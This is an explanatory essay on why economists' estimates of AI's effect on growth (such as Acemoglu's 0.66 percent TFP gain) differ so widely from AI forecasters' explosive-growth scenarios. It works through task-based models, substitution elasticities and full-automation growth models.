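# Do Mainstream Economic Models of AI Neglect Transformative Scenarios?

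## What do economists and AI forecasters disagree about?

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have published many predictions of how much AI will add to economic growth. They range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year to growth of 30 percent a year. Many people who build or forecast AI think the low figures come from models that omit the most important case, in which AI can do nearly everything people do. Many economists, and some computer scientists, think the high figures come from untested models.

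In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) collected many of these predictions, from fourteen studies dated March 2023 to September 2025. The lowest, from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Twelve of the fourteen are below 3 points, including 0.2 in an International Monetary Fund study of Europe and 1.5 from the bank Goldman Sachs. The other two are 18 and 30. The 30 comes from GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI. The 18 comes from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, so the high figures do not all come from outside the profession.

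The figures in the list are not quite comparable, either. Acemoglu's is for US productivity, while GATE's is for world output. Cunningham labels the column "excess growth", but Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is the total growth rate in their scenario, not growth on top of the usual 2 percent.

Some growth predictions fall between those of economists and AI forecasters. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, which calls double-digit growth extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) inferred long-run growth of about 7 percent from technology firms' spending, with a great deal of risk around that estimate. On an Epoch AI podcast, one speaker who had publicly predicted 10 percent a year by 2035 expected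 economists to call that insane and AI people to call it insanely low.

Growth compounds, so small differences in the rate become very large ones in the size of the economy.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years (today = 100) | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 | 128 | Close to US growth now |
| 7% | 10 | 197 | Wachter and Wachter's long-run average |
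| 15% | 5 | 405 | Top of Amodei's range |
| 18% | 4.2 | 523 | Korinek and Suh's scenario |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 | Epoch AI's GATE model |

Adding Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to annual growth of 2 percent would shorten the economy's doubling time from 35 years to a little under 34, a change too small for people to notice. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines "explosive growth" as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, and the term is still used. At 30 percent, the economy would be about fourteen times its present size in a decade.

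Wall Street's growth forecasts are far lower. They put US growth at 2.6 percent in 2026 and between 1.9 and 2.5 percent in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026). Past growth also supports the lower forecasts. Dolan's *Can AI break a 150-year trend without overheating the economy?* reports the asset manager BlackRock's finding that steam, electricity and computers all failed to shift US growth from its trend of about 2 percent a year. BlackRock still thinks AI might do so, because it could speed up invention itself.

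### The terms behind the numbers

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and GDP growth is the yearly rise in that value after inflation. Many of the low estimates measure something narrower. RAND, a research organisation, splits growth in output per hour of work into three parts: better-skilled labour, more equipment per worker, and total factor productivity (TFP), which is the residual that the first two don't explain. Building data centres can therefore raise GDP without raising TFP. The size of an estimate also depends on the measure used. Cunningham's list puts one study from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year of TFP growth, but the same result is 0.4 to 0.9 points when measured as labour productivity growth.

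Most of the low estimates come from task-based models, which treat the economy as a set of tasks done by either people or machines. In the simplest version, the gain is the share of tasks that AI takes on multiplied by the saving on each. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an Oxford researcher's opinion piece in The Korea Times, applies much the same reasoning to whole industries. It argues that even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up roughly 20 percent of the US and British economies, total output would rise by only 20 percent. The piece presents this as proof that Amodei's hopes are an illusion. They may be, but a 20 percent gain spread over ten years would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, more than most of the studies in Cunningham's list predict.

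What happens as machines take on more and more tasks depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input or task makes up for less of another. Suppose output needs two tasks in equal weight, research and construction, in amounts $a$ and $b$. Economists commonly write

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}a^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}b^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

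where $\sigma$ is the elasticity. Start with one unit of each, then let AI supply a hundred times as much research while construction stays put. If the elasticity is 0.5, output goes up 1.98 times, and no amount of further research can push it past double. If the elasticity is 2, output goes up about thirtyfold. Below one, every task is essential, and the tasks that AI cannot yet do become "weak links" that limit the total. Two economists can agree completely on what AI will be able to do and still land far apart because they chose different values for this one number.

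Economists and AI forecasters also disagree about diffusion, the spread of an existing technology through firms and households. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the example of medical scans. AI may read them more accurately than most radiologists, but to use it a hospital still needs approval for the device, clarity about who pays when the software misses a tumour, and an insurer willing to reimburse the reading. AI Frontiers attributes the gap between the estimates from Goldman Sachs (1.5 points a year) and the OECD (around 0.5) to how much each expects such obstacles to slow adoption.

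Economists and AI forecasters also disagree about whether AI can automate research. If AI only makes existing work cheaper, output rises to a higher level and then grows at its old rate. But growth can keep accelerating if AI produces new ideas and the supply of AI researchers grows with the supply of computer chips. Whether a forecast assumes this explains much of the gap between predictions of 3 percent and 30 percent annual growth.

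Part of the spread comes from comparing different kinds of statement. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and a conditional forecast is a claim about what would happen if a stated condition came true. The survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected both. Its median respondents expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year, but about 4 percent when the organisers told the experts to assume rapid AI progress, with machines surpassing people at many mental and physical tasks. A scenario is a worked-out possible future, and it need not come with a probability. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent comes from a scenario in which AI automates all work within 20 years. They also work through one in which AI never automates all work.

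People often quote scenario figures as forecasts. GATE's 30 percent is one example, though Cunningham quotes the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, as writing "i don't personally predict 30% mean annual gdp growth" for the United States over the next ten years. Nearly every account of the dispute sets that number against Acemoglu's, which compares a model's output under one set of assumptions with an economist's actual expectation.

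### Transformative AI and AGI

Most of the argument uses two terms, transformative AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society and the economy is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The idea goes back to Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. AGI is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do. Because the first term is defined by effects and the second by abilities, one could arrive without the other. A narrower system might transform the economy by automating research alone, or AGI might exist for years while firms worked out how to use it.

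Neither term has an agreed test. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal list several candidates in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. One, proposed by the investor Vinod Khosla, is AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. They object that the set of human tasks keeps changing, and that by this sort of measure machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800. Another candidate is an AI that can replace any remote worker. A third is economic growth of at least 30 percent a year, but using this test makes it true by definition that transformative AI brings explosive growth.

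The definition of AGI is even less settled. A literature survey two decades ago found more than seventy definitions of intelligence, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), and the leading AI companies each use their own definition of AGI. When researchers announced in 2023 that they saw "sparks" of AGI in a new model, people largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

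Small changes in a question's wording can move AI researchers' forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey in which AI researchers estimated when machines would outperform humans at every task and when labour would be fully automated. The median answers were 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart, though a casual reader would take the two events for the same thing.

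An economist who says AI will add under one percent to output in a decade and a forecaster who says AGI will bring growth of 30 percent may not be contradicting each other. The economist is talking about software much like today's, while the forecaster is talking about a machine that does not yet exist. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, think this explains most of the spread, because AI researchers expect AGI and, with a few exceptions, economists do not. It cannot explain all of it, since Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition.

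### Four claims and a counter-charge

The complaint that economists neglect transformative AI usually arrives as a single accusation. It contains at least four, and they need different evidence.

Critics say that economists' models hold AI's abilities fixed. O'Neill and colleagues argue that the low estimates account only for what recent AI models such as GPT-4 can do and ignore what later ones will do. On this view, a ten-year projection based on a 2023 system is out of date before it is published. Checking the claim requires looking at which numbers can change in the economic models.

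They also say that economics has no models of full automation, so an economist who did take AGI seriously would have nothing to work with. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists papers that can be used to test this claim, from work by Aghion, Jones and Jones in 2019 to papers by Restrepo, Korinek and others. A milder version of the claim is that such models exist but have little influence on the estimates that governments and central banks use.

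Another complaint is that economists avoid the subject for social reasons. Critics argue that taking AGI seriously sounds like science fiction, so economists protect their reputations by writing about something else. Some of the pressure for change comes from inside the discipline. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* records a speech that Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the organisers, gave at a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference in September 2025. He told participants that economists must "radically increase" their attention to AI, and asked them to "suspend disbelief" and assume that a very powerful version exists. His request suggests that economists had held back, but it does not show why. They might have had ordinary scientific reasons for not modelling a technology that nobody had built.

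The most sweeping claim is that advanced AI breaks the basic assumptions of economics, so adding AGI to existing models would not be enough. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) uses the example of the First Welfare Theorem, which states that, under certain conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. The theorem relies on a clear division between people, who make choices and whose welfare counts, and everything else, which is a tool. An AI that buys on someone's behalf, or shapes what that person wants, fits neither category. The paper restates the theorem with extra conditions, and the original follows as a special case. If other economic results can be repaired in the same way, the claim is weaker than it sounds.

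Economists and other sceptics respond that AI-futures work is unvalidated. This work consists of forecasts, scenarios and models, mostly from outside university economics, of how advanced AI will develop and what it will change. The criticism does not contradict any of the four claims. Economists could be leaving out the most important case even if the people who include it cannot reliably predict what happens next. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique of long-range technology prediction, notes that Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead and was sceptical of anyone who looked further. Sarma and colleagues take short timelines seriously and want governments to plan for them, but find that the field's influential models lack independent validation. They want these models to get the kind of hostile scrutiny that climate models and macroeconomic projections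 get, from institutions independent of the companies whose future is being forecast. They also find that too few forecasts have come due to provide much of a check on the forecasters' accuracy.

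## How do economists arrive at small estimates of AI's effect?

Most of the small estimates come from the simplest task-based model, which multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. The economists Haskel and Corrado call this "task accounting" and describe it as the prevailing method. In the best-known example, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years.

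### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose one industry becomes slightly more productive. In an economy with competitive markets and no distortions, the gain to the whole economy equals the industry's own gain multiplied by its sales as a share of GDP:

$$\Delta \ln \mathrm{TFP} \approx \sum_i \lambda_i \, \Delta \ln A_i$$

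Here $A_i$ is productivity in industry $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is that industry's sales divided by GDP. If trucking firms have sales worth 2 percent of GDP and become 10 percent more productive, the whole economy becomes about 0.2 percent more productive.

In an efficient economy, economists can estimate the effect of a small change from the direct saving alone, without knowing which customers switch to trucks or where the spare drivers go. Labour and capital are already used where they are worth most, so moving a little of either elsewhere gains almost nothing.

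Acemoglu applies the theorem to tasks instead of industries. He estimates AI's effect by multiplying the share of GDP that comes from affected tasks by the average cost saving on them. This covers both tasks that AI takes over completely and tasks in which it makes workers more productive.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu began with the tasks that are "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could do all or a good part of each one. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had already scored the tasks in American occupations for exposure, with help from GPT-4. Acemoglu combined the scores by occupation, weighted each occupation by its share of US wages, and found that 20 percent of labour tasks were exposed.

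Using AI on a task can cost more than it saves, so Acemoglu counted only the exposed tasks where AI would pay for itself. He took that share from a study of computer vision (AI that interprets images) by Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated it at 23 percent. Multiplying it by the 20 percent of all tasks that are exposed gives 4.6 percent, the share of tasks he estimates AI will affect within ten years.

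Acemoglu based his estimate of the saving on each task on two experiments with AI tools, which found gains of 40 percent in professional writing and 14 percent in customer service. He took the average, 27 percent, as the saving in labour costs. Wages make up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the saving in total cost is 14.4 percent.

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

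The result is 0.66 percent over ten years, or a bit over 0.06 percentage points a year. Many comparisons show 0.07 instead because they use an earlier draft. Marginal Revolution's April 2024 blog post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, quotes the draft's abstract, which gives a ten-year figure of 0.71 percent. A labour share of 0.57 reproduces the draft figure, and one of about 0.53 reproduces the published one.

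Acemoglu thinks that even 0.66 percent may be too high. The experiments covered work that is easy for AI to learn, where people can easily tell a good result from a bad one. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and AI has to learn mostly by copying people. He supposes that at most 73 percent of exposed tasks are easy, and that hard tasks save about a quarter as much as easy ones. These assumptions, which he calls speculative, lower the total to 0.53 percent.

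GDP rises by more than TFP, since firms invest in equipment when productivity improves. Acemoglu estimates a GDP gain of 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the decade. It could reach about 1.5 percent if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation.

### Which inputs drive the result

Doubling any one input doubles the estimate, so it matters how much each input could reasonably change. The share of exposed tasks could change a lot even with no change in the technology.

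Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, used the same task scores as Acemoglu but got 40 percent instead of 20. Arnon works at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a group that projects the effects of economic policy. The estimates differ because the two economists read the scores differently. Eloundou's team sorted tasks into five categories by how much of the task AI could do, scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A score of 0.5 covers tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 percent. Acemoglu meant to count every task of which AI could do more than half, but according to Arnon, he read 0.5 as exactly half and so left out the whole middle category.

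Correcting this doubles the estimate to about 1.3 percent over ten years. That is still small, but Acemoglu presents 0.66 percent as an upper bound, and a different reading of his own data gives a much higher figure.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept Acemoglu's formula but changed nearly every number in it. They put exposure at 60 percent, based on a study of the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks they involve. That study does not measure exposure as a share of GDP, but they assume the share would be similar. They also objected to Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent for the share of exposed tasks worth automating. That figure reflects what computer vision cost when it was estimated, so keeping it for a decade means assuming that AI will not get cheaper to use. They estimate that if computing costs keep falling by about 22 percent a year, AI will be worth using in about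 half of exposed tasks within ten years.

To estimate the labour saving, they added an experiment in which programmers gained 56 percent. They also replaced the 14 percent for customer service with 25 percent, because the workers in that study kept improving for some months after getting the tool. These changes bring the average to 40 percent. Acemoglu had left the programming result out of his main estimate because he doubted that it applied widely. He reports that adding it, or allowing for cheaper chips, still leaves the ten-year gain at around 0.9 percent.

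With Aghion and Bunel's inputs the sum becomes

$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.57 \approx 0.068$$

This is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. The table starts from Acemoglu's inputs and changes them one at a time.

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Labour saving of 40%, not 27% | 1.0% |
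| Exposed share of 40%, not 20% (Arnon) | 1.3% |
| Half of exposed tasks worth automating, not 23% | 1.4% |
| Exposed share of 60%, not 20% | 2.0% |
| 80% of exposed tasks worth automating (computing costs halve every year) | 2.3% |
| All of Aghion and Bunel's central inputs together | 6.8% |

Exposure and profitability account for most of the difference between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. Aghion and Bunel use three times Acemoglu's figure for exposure and more than twice his figure for the profitable share. Their labour saving is only 50 percent higher, so the experiments on workers that measure it matter least, though they get most of the publicity. The evidence is also weakest for exposure and profitability. Nobody has measured the profitable share for language models as Svanberg and colleagues did for computer vision, and credible estimates of exposure range from 18.5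 to 68 percent. Using the lowest and highest value of every input, Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

Another version of the calculation replaces exposure scores with records of what people use AI for. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, reports that Anthropic used data from its Claude models this way and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. Anthropic sells those models, but its estimates overlap with Aghion and Bunel's range.

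The formula also cannot give a gain larger than the labour share, because no input can exceed 100 percent. If AI could do every task in the economy, was always worth using, and cut labour costs to nothing, the formula would put the gain at about 53 percent over ten years, or 4.4 percent a year. An economist who uses this method therefore rules out explosive growth, and with it the 18 and 30 percent figures, before looking at any evidence about AI.

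### Small changes and large ones

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. When a task becomes much cheaper, its share of spending changes too, so the weight $\lambda$ is no longer the right one. The economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended the theorem in 2019 by adding the next term:

$$\Delta \ln \mathrm{TFP} \approx \lambda \, \Delta \ln A + \tfrac{1}{2} \, \frac{d\lambda}{d \ln A} \, (\Delta \ln A)^2$$

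The sign of the new term depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below one, spending shifts from the cheaper task to tasks that are still expensive, so the cheaper task's weight falls and the gain is smaller than Hulten's formula implies. If it is above one, people buy so much more of the cheaper task that its weight rises, and the gain is larger than the formula implies.

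The next table shows how much this matters in Acemoglu's case and in one where half of all tasks become 90 percent cheaper, which is closer to what AI forecasters have in mind. The exact results assume that labour and capital can move freely between tasks.

| Method | 4.6% of tasks become 14.4% cheaper | Half of all tasks become 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Share multiplied by saving | 0.66% | 45% |
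| Exact, elasticity of 0.5 | 0.69% | 131% |
| Exact, elasticity of 1 | 0.72% | 216% |
| Exact, elasticity of 2 | 0.77% | 450% |

The change Acemoglu considers is small enough that the approximation in Hulten's theorem hardly affects his estimate. The theorem's failure for large changes is therefore no objection to the estimate, and anyone who accepts his inputs should accept something very close to his answer.

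The simple product is no longer useful for the large change, where it is too low at every elasticity. When a task's cost falls to a tenth, the task becomes ten times as productive, but the product counts this as a gain of only 90 percent. The exact answers differ by a factor of more than three, depending on the elasticity. Low elasticities still hold growth back. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would at most quadruple even if half of all tasks became free, since the other half would be weak links. Baqaee and Farhi's result therefore gives some support to both sides, because the simple product cannot describe a transformation but the corrected calculation does not necessarily produce one.

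### The OECD and Penn Wharton estimates

Three economists at the OECD, Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, start as Acemoglu does and then model industries separately. According to Cunningham, they assume that AI cuts costs by 30 percent on the tasks where firms use it. In their model, industries also save when AI makes the services they buy, such as accounting or software, cheaper. But the industries that AI barely helps take up a growing share of GDP as the others get cheaper, which lowers average productivity growth, an effect economists call Baumol's growth disease.

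Their 2024 estimate for the United States, 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year, is about four to nine times Acemoglu's. A later version raises it to 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to the abstract quoted by himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*, a Japanese economics blog. A separate OECD study of the G7 countries found up to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth a year in the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology industries, and as little as half that in several of the others.

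Arnon adds a timetable to Acemoglu's formula. Past workplace technologies such as personal computers reached 40 to 50 percent of workers in their first decade and spread more slowly after that, and he expects AI to follow a similar path. He starts with Acemoglu's 23 percent figure for tasks worth automating but lets it rise over time, and he assumes the labour saving grows from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. He projects that AI will raise productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Its contribution to annual productivity growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fades as firms run out of new places to use AI. A permanent boost of less than 0.04 points remains because the faster-growing industries become a larger part of the economy.

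All the estimates here have this kind of fading built in, because they include only savings on existing work. Aghion and Bunel expect the effects they measure to fade in the same way. They also made estimates by assuming that AI will raise productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s (an extra 1.3 percentage points a year) or as much as digital technology did in the United States around 2000 (0.8 points). They treat that boost as temporary too.

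The agreement among the low estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Seven of the fourteen studies in Cunningham's list use Acemoglu's framework or build on it, including his own. An International Monetary Fund study of Europe reused his inputs of roughly 20, 23 and 27 percent almost unchanged. A European Central Bank study used GPT-4 to score nearly 17,000 tasks afresh, but then applied the same formula. These studies are useful checks on Acemoglu's inputs, but they don't test his method.

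### The fixed-capability objection

The main objection is that the formula tracks the spread of AI but leaves out its continuing improvement. Cunningham (2025) writes in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that both Acemoglu and Aghion & Bunel "effectively assume that AI will not get any better".

Acemoglu's main estimate comes close to assuming that AI's capabilities stay fixed. His figure for labour savings comes from experiments with tools from the first wave of chatbots, and he applies it to the whole decade. The exposure scores he uses do allow for software that developers might build on top of language models and for some expected progress in related technologies. But they are still guesses from 2023 about what AI could do, and the formula never updates them.

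This criticism applies less to the other studies. Aghion and Bunel let AI become much cheaper, but not more capable. Arnon lets the savings grow, and the OECD economists run scenarios with different levels of exposure. But none of them models how AI's abilities improve as companies spend more on chips and research.

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok develops the objection in more detail by asking how many exposure studies from 2018 would have listed graphic design and creative writing. Within a few years those jobs were near the top of the list, and he expects heavy investment in AI to bring similar surprises. If he is right, the 20 percent exposure figure is the input most likely to be out of date, and it is also one of the two inputs that most affect the final estimate.

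Tabarrok's larger complaint is that the formula leaves out some of the ways AI could raise productivity. Acemoglu lists four and includes only two in his estimate. One that he leaves out is "deepening", in which AI improves work that machines already do. He excludes it on the grounds that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over, but he also applies his numbers to AI in general. Tabarrok points out that the technology behind chatbots already helps to steer cars, train robots and detect card fraud, and that much of the growth in the second industrial revolution came from improving work that factories had already mechanised.

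The most serious omission may be deepening, the continued improvement of machines at tasks they already do. In a study of past automation, Jones and Tonetti argue that a firm hands a task to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate the difference at 3 percentage points a year or more across the industries they examined. Acemoglu's formula includes one saving for each task and no further improvement.

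The estimate also leaves out new tasks, meaning products and kinds of work that did not exist before. Acemoglu agrees that these could raise productivity more than savings on existing tasks. He gives no estimate for the beneficial ones, but he makes a rough calculation for harmful ones such as deepfakes and manipulative advertising. In his example, AI adds 2 percent to measured GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of their consumption. Tabarrok is right that estimating only the harmful tasks is lopsided, but this calculation is not part of the 0.66 percent estimate.

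Acemoglu leaves out any AI-driven speedup of scientific research because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also leave it out, but say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound.

The objection therefore has two parts. The first is that AI could do more tasks, at lower cost, than the formula's inputs assume. Raising those inputs increases the estimate from 0.07 points a year to perhaps one point, with a ceiling a little above four. The second is that the formula leaves out mechanisms that could push growth past that ceiling, such as AI that produces new ideas or unlimited numbers of machines that can replace workers. Cunningham's line is about the first part, but most of the difference between Acemoglu and the AI forecasters comes from the second.

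### A forecast or a conditional one?

Acemoglu's defenders can point out that he limits his paper to about ten years, names the channels he omits and gives a reason for each. He also writes that forecasting AI's effects is extremely difficult and has to rest on speculative assumptions. The International Monetary Fund economists cut the horizon to five years because, as Cunningham reports, the framework does not capture longer-term transformation.

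In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune interview from June 2026, Acemoglu put the gain at roughly 0.55 percent over the next decade, with about 5 percent of tasks profitably automated. Those are almost exactly the numbers in his paper from two years and several generations of AI models earlier. He said that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", and he doubted that it was near. He thinks current models do badly on too many parts of real work, especially where human judgement counts most.

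In this answer, Acemoglu concedes part of his critics' argument, since he would not expect his estimate to hold if AGI arrived within the decade. His calculation is therefore a conditional forecast of the gain from AI. It assumes that the list of exposed tasks stays roughly as Eloundou's team drew it up, that most of those tasks are not worth automating, and that AI does little for science. He makes nearly the same point in the paper, where he writes that very large gains are hard to reach if we take the framework and existing estimates seriously.

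But Acemoglu also uses the number as an unconditional forecast. He writes that the effect over the next ten years "should be no more than" 0.66 percent, and Lichtenberg reports the 0.55 percent as Acemoglu's estimate of what AI will deliver. An unconditional forecast assumes that the conditions will hold until the mid-2030s. That assumption may be correct, but it comes from his judgement of AI, not from the economics in the paper.

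The difference matters most to people who have to plan for more than one outcome. Suppose someone thinks Acemoglu's estimate is by far the most likely result but gives a one-in-twenty chance to Korinek and Suh's scenario of 18 percent growth, about 16 points above normal. The expected boost to growth is then close to 0.9 points a year, more than ten times Acemoglu's figure, even though his estimate is still the most likely outcome. Nearly all of that expected boost comes from the unlikely scenario, and no version of the formula can be used to estimate that scenario's probability.

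## What do economic models predict if AI can do most human work?

Economists have had models of full automation since at least 2001, when Robin Hanson extended a standard growth model to include machines that could do every job. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a widely used version in 2019. Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) puts the main models into common notation. It finds that if machines can replace workers in production, growth speeds up dramatically and labour's share of income collapses under almost any standard assumptions. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu similarly write in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that standard models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can effectively replace people in most or all tasks.

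Economics does have models of a transformation, but critics are more justified in saying that these models have little influence on published estimates. Aghion co-wrote the 2019 paper, in which growth can become infinite, but his estimate with Bunel is far lower. According to Trammell and Korinek, such estimates often leave out AI's effect on research, partly because economists understand production better than research.

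Two feedback loops drive the acceleration in these models. In the production loop, machines make goods, including more machines. In the research loop, AI comes up with ideas that improve AI.

### The production loop

Today, extra machines are of limited use without extra people to work with them. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is one, and machines earn 40 percent of income, doubling the number of machines with the same workforce raises output by only 32 percent. But it also doubles wear and tear, so an economy that adds only machines eventually spends all its investment on replacements.

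If machines can do anything a worker can, output becomes

$$Y = aK + bL$$

where $K$ is the number of machines, $L$ is the number of workers, and $a$ and $b$ are what each machine and each worker produces in a year. Doubling the machines now doubles what they produce, however few people there are. If the economy invests a share $s$ of its output and a share $\delta$ of its machines wears out each year, growth settles at $sa - \delta$ once machines do most of the work. This growth needs no new ideas. Labour's share of income, $bL/Y$, shrinks towards zero as machines multiply.

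How fast such an economy grows depends on how quickly machines produce output worth as much as they cost. Suppose the economy invests 25 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its machines a year. If a machine takes three and a half years to produce its own cost in output, the economy grows only about 2 percent a year. Growth of 30 percent requires machines that do this in under nine months. Replacing workers therefore leads to explosive growth only if the machines are also cheap relative to what they produce. But firms would have a strong incentive to improve the machines, since a shortage of workers would no longer limit output, and growth would speed up as long as the machines kept producing more relative to their cost.

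Aghion, Jones and Jones's model helps explain why two centuries of automation have not already done this. In the model, the economy is a set of essential tasks. As machines take over some tasks, workers move into the others. Each time the share of tasks only people can do halves, twice as many workers are available for each remaining task, which has the same effect as making every worker more productive. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at a steady rate.

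Growth takes off when machines can do every task, or when tasks become automatable faster than machines are built to do them. In the second case, which Korinek and Suh worked out, people still do some of the tasks that machines could do, and one more machine is worth as much as a certain number of extra workers. The economy then follows the equation above even though automation is incomplete. In their simulations, wages rise at first and then fall to a low level, although Trammell and Korinek point out that the same data fit a different final wage.

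In the long run, rapid growth with a falling labour share may not require rapid progress in AI. Suppose somebody can already build a robot that does all human work, but it costs too much to be worth using. As the economy grows, wages rise but the robot's price need not, so firms will eventually buy it. Trammell and Korinek conclude that this kind of growth will probably arrive at some point, whether or not it is close.

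A common objection is that land, energy and minerals would run short. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is a long way off. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth. If resources kept a 5 percent share and machines earned the other 95 percent, productivity growth of 1 percent a year would support output growth of 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when machines earn a third of income. Growth would no longer accelerate forever, however. If other inputs were poor substitutes for resources, with an elasticity of substitution below one, resources would eventually hold output back much more.

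### The research loop

Growth theorists often describe research with an equation of the kind Charles Jones used in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\phi} R^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the level of technology and $R$ is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help. If $\lambda$ is one, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent $\phi$ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. When $\phi$ is below one, a fixed number of researchers produces growth that keeps slowing, so steady growth requires a growing number of researchers.

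Better technology does not directly create more human researchers, but it can create more AI researchers. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Research input then rises in proportion to $A$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\phi+\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If $\phi + \lambda$ is below one, technology keeps improving but its growth rate falls. If the sum is exactly one, growth is steady. If it is above one, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times add up to a finite total. Technology that starts out growing at a rate $g_0$ then becomes infinite after

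$$T = \frac{1}{g_0\,(\phi+\lambda-1)}$$

years. The table shows what happens to technology that starts at a level of 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 50 percent a year.

| $\phi + \lambda$ | Level after 2 years | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 12.9 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | infinite | infinite |

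Early progress does little to show which row applies. After two years, the level is 2.5 on the path that slows down (a sum of 0.8) and 3.1 on the path that explodes (a sum of 1.2), a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data.

Economists call the infinite result a singularity. Technology can't actually become infinite, so the result means that it would improve until it reached a limit the equation leaves out. One possible limit is the number of useful technologies to discover. If that number is finite, $\phi$ must eventually fall without bound, and progress stops.

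### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

Economists can't observe $\phi$ directly, but they can estimate whether $\phi + \lambda$ exceeds one by comparing the growth rates of technology and research input. When both grow steadily, technology grows $\lambda/(1-\phi)$ times as fast as research input. If $\phi$ is below one, this ratio exceeds one exactly when $\phi + \lambda$ does. Trammell and Korinek collected several estimates of this ratio.

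| Field | Estimate of $\lambda/(1-\phi)$ |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 |
| Whole economy, adjusted for researchers' ability | about 3/5 |
| AI software | above 1 |
| Computer chips | about 5 |

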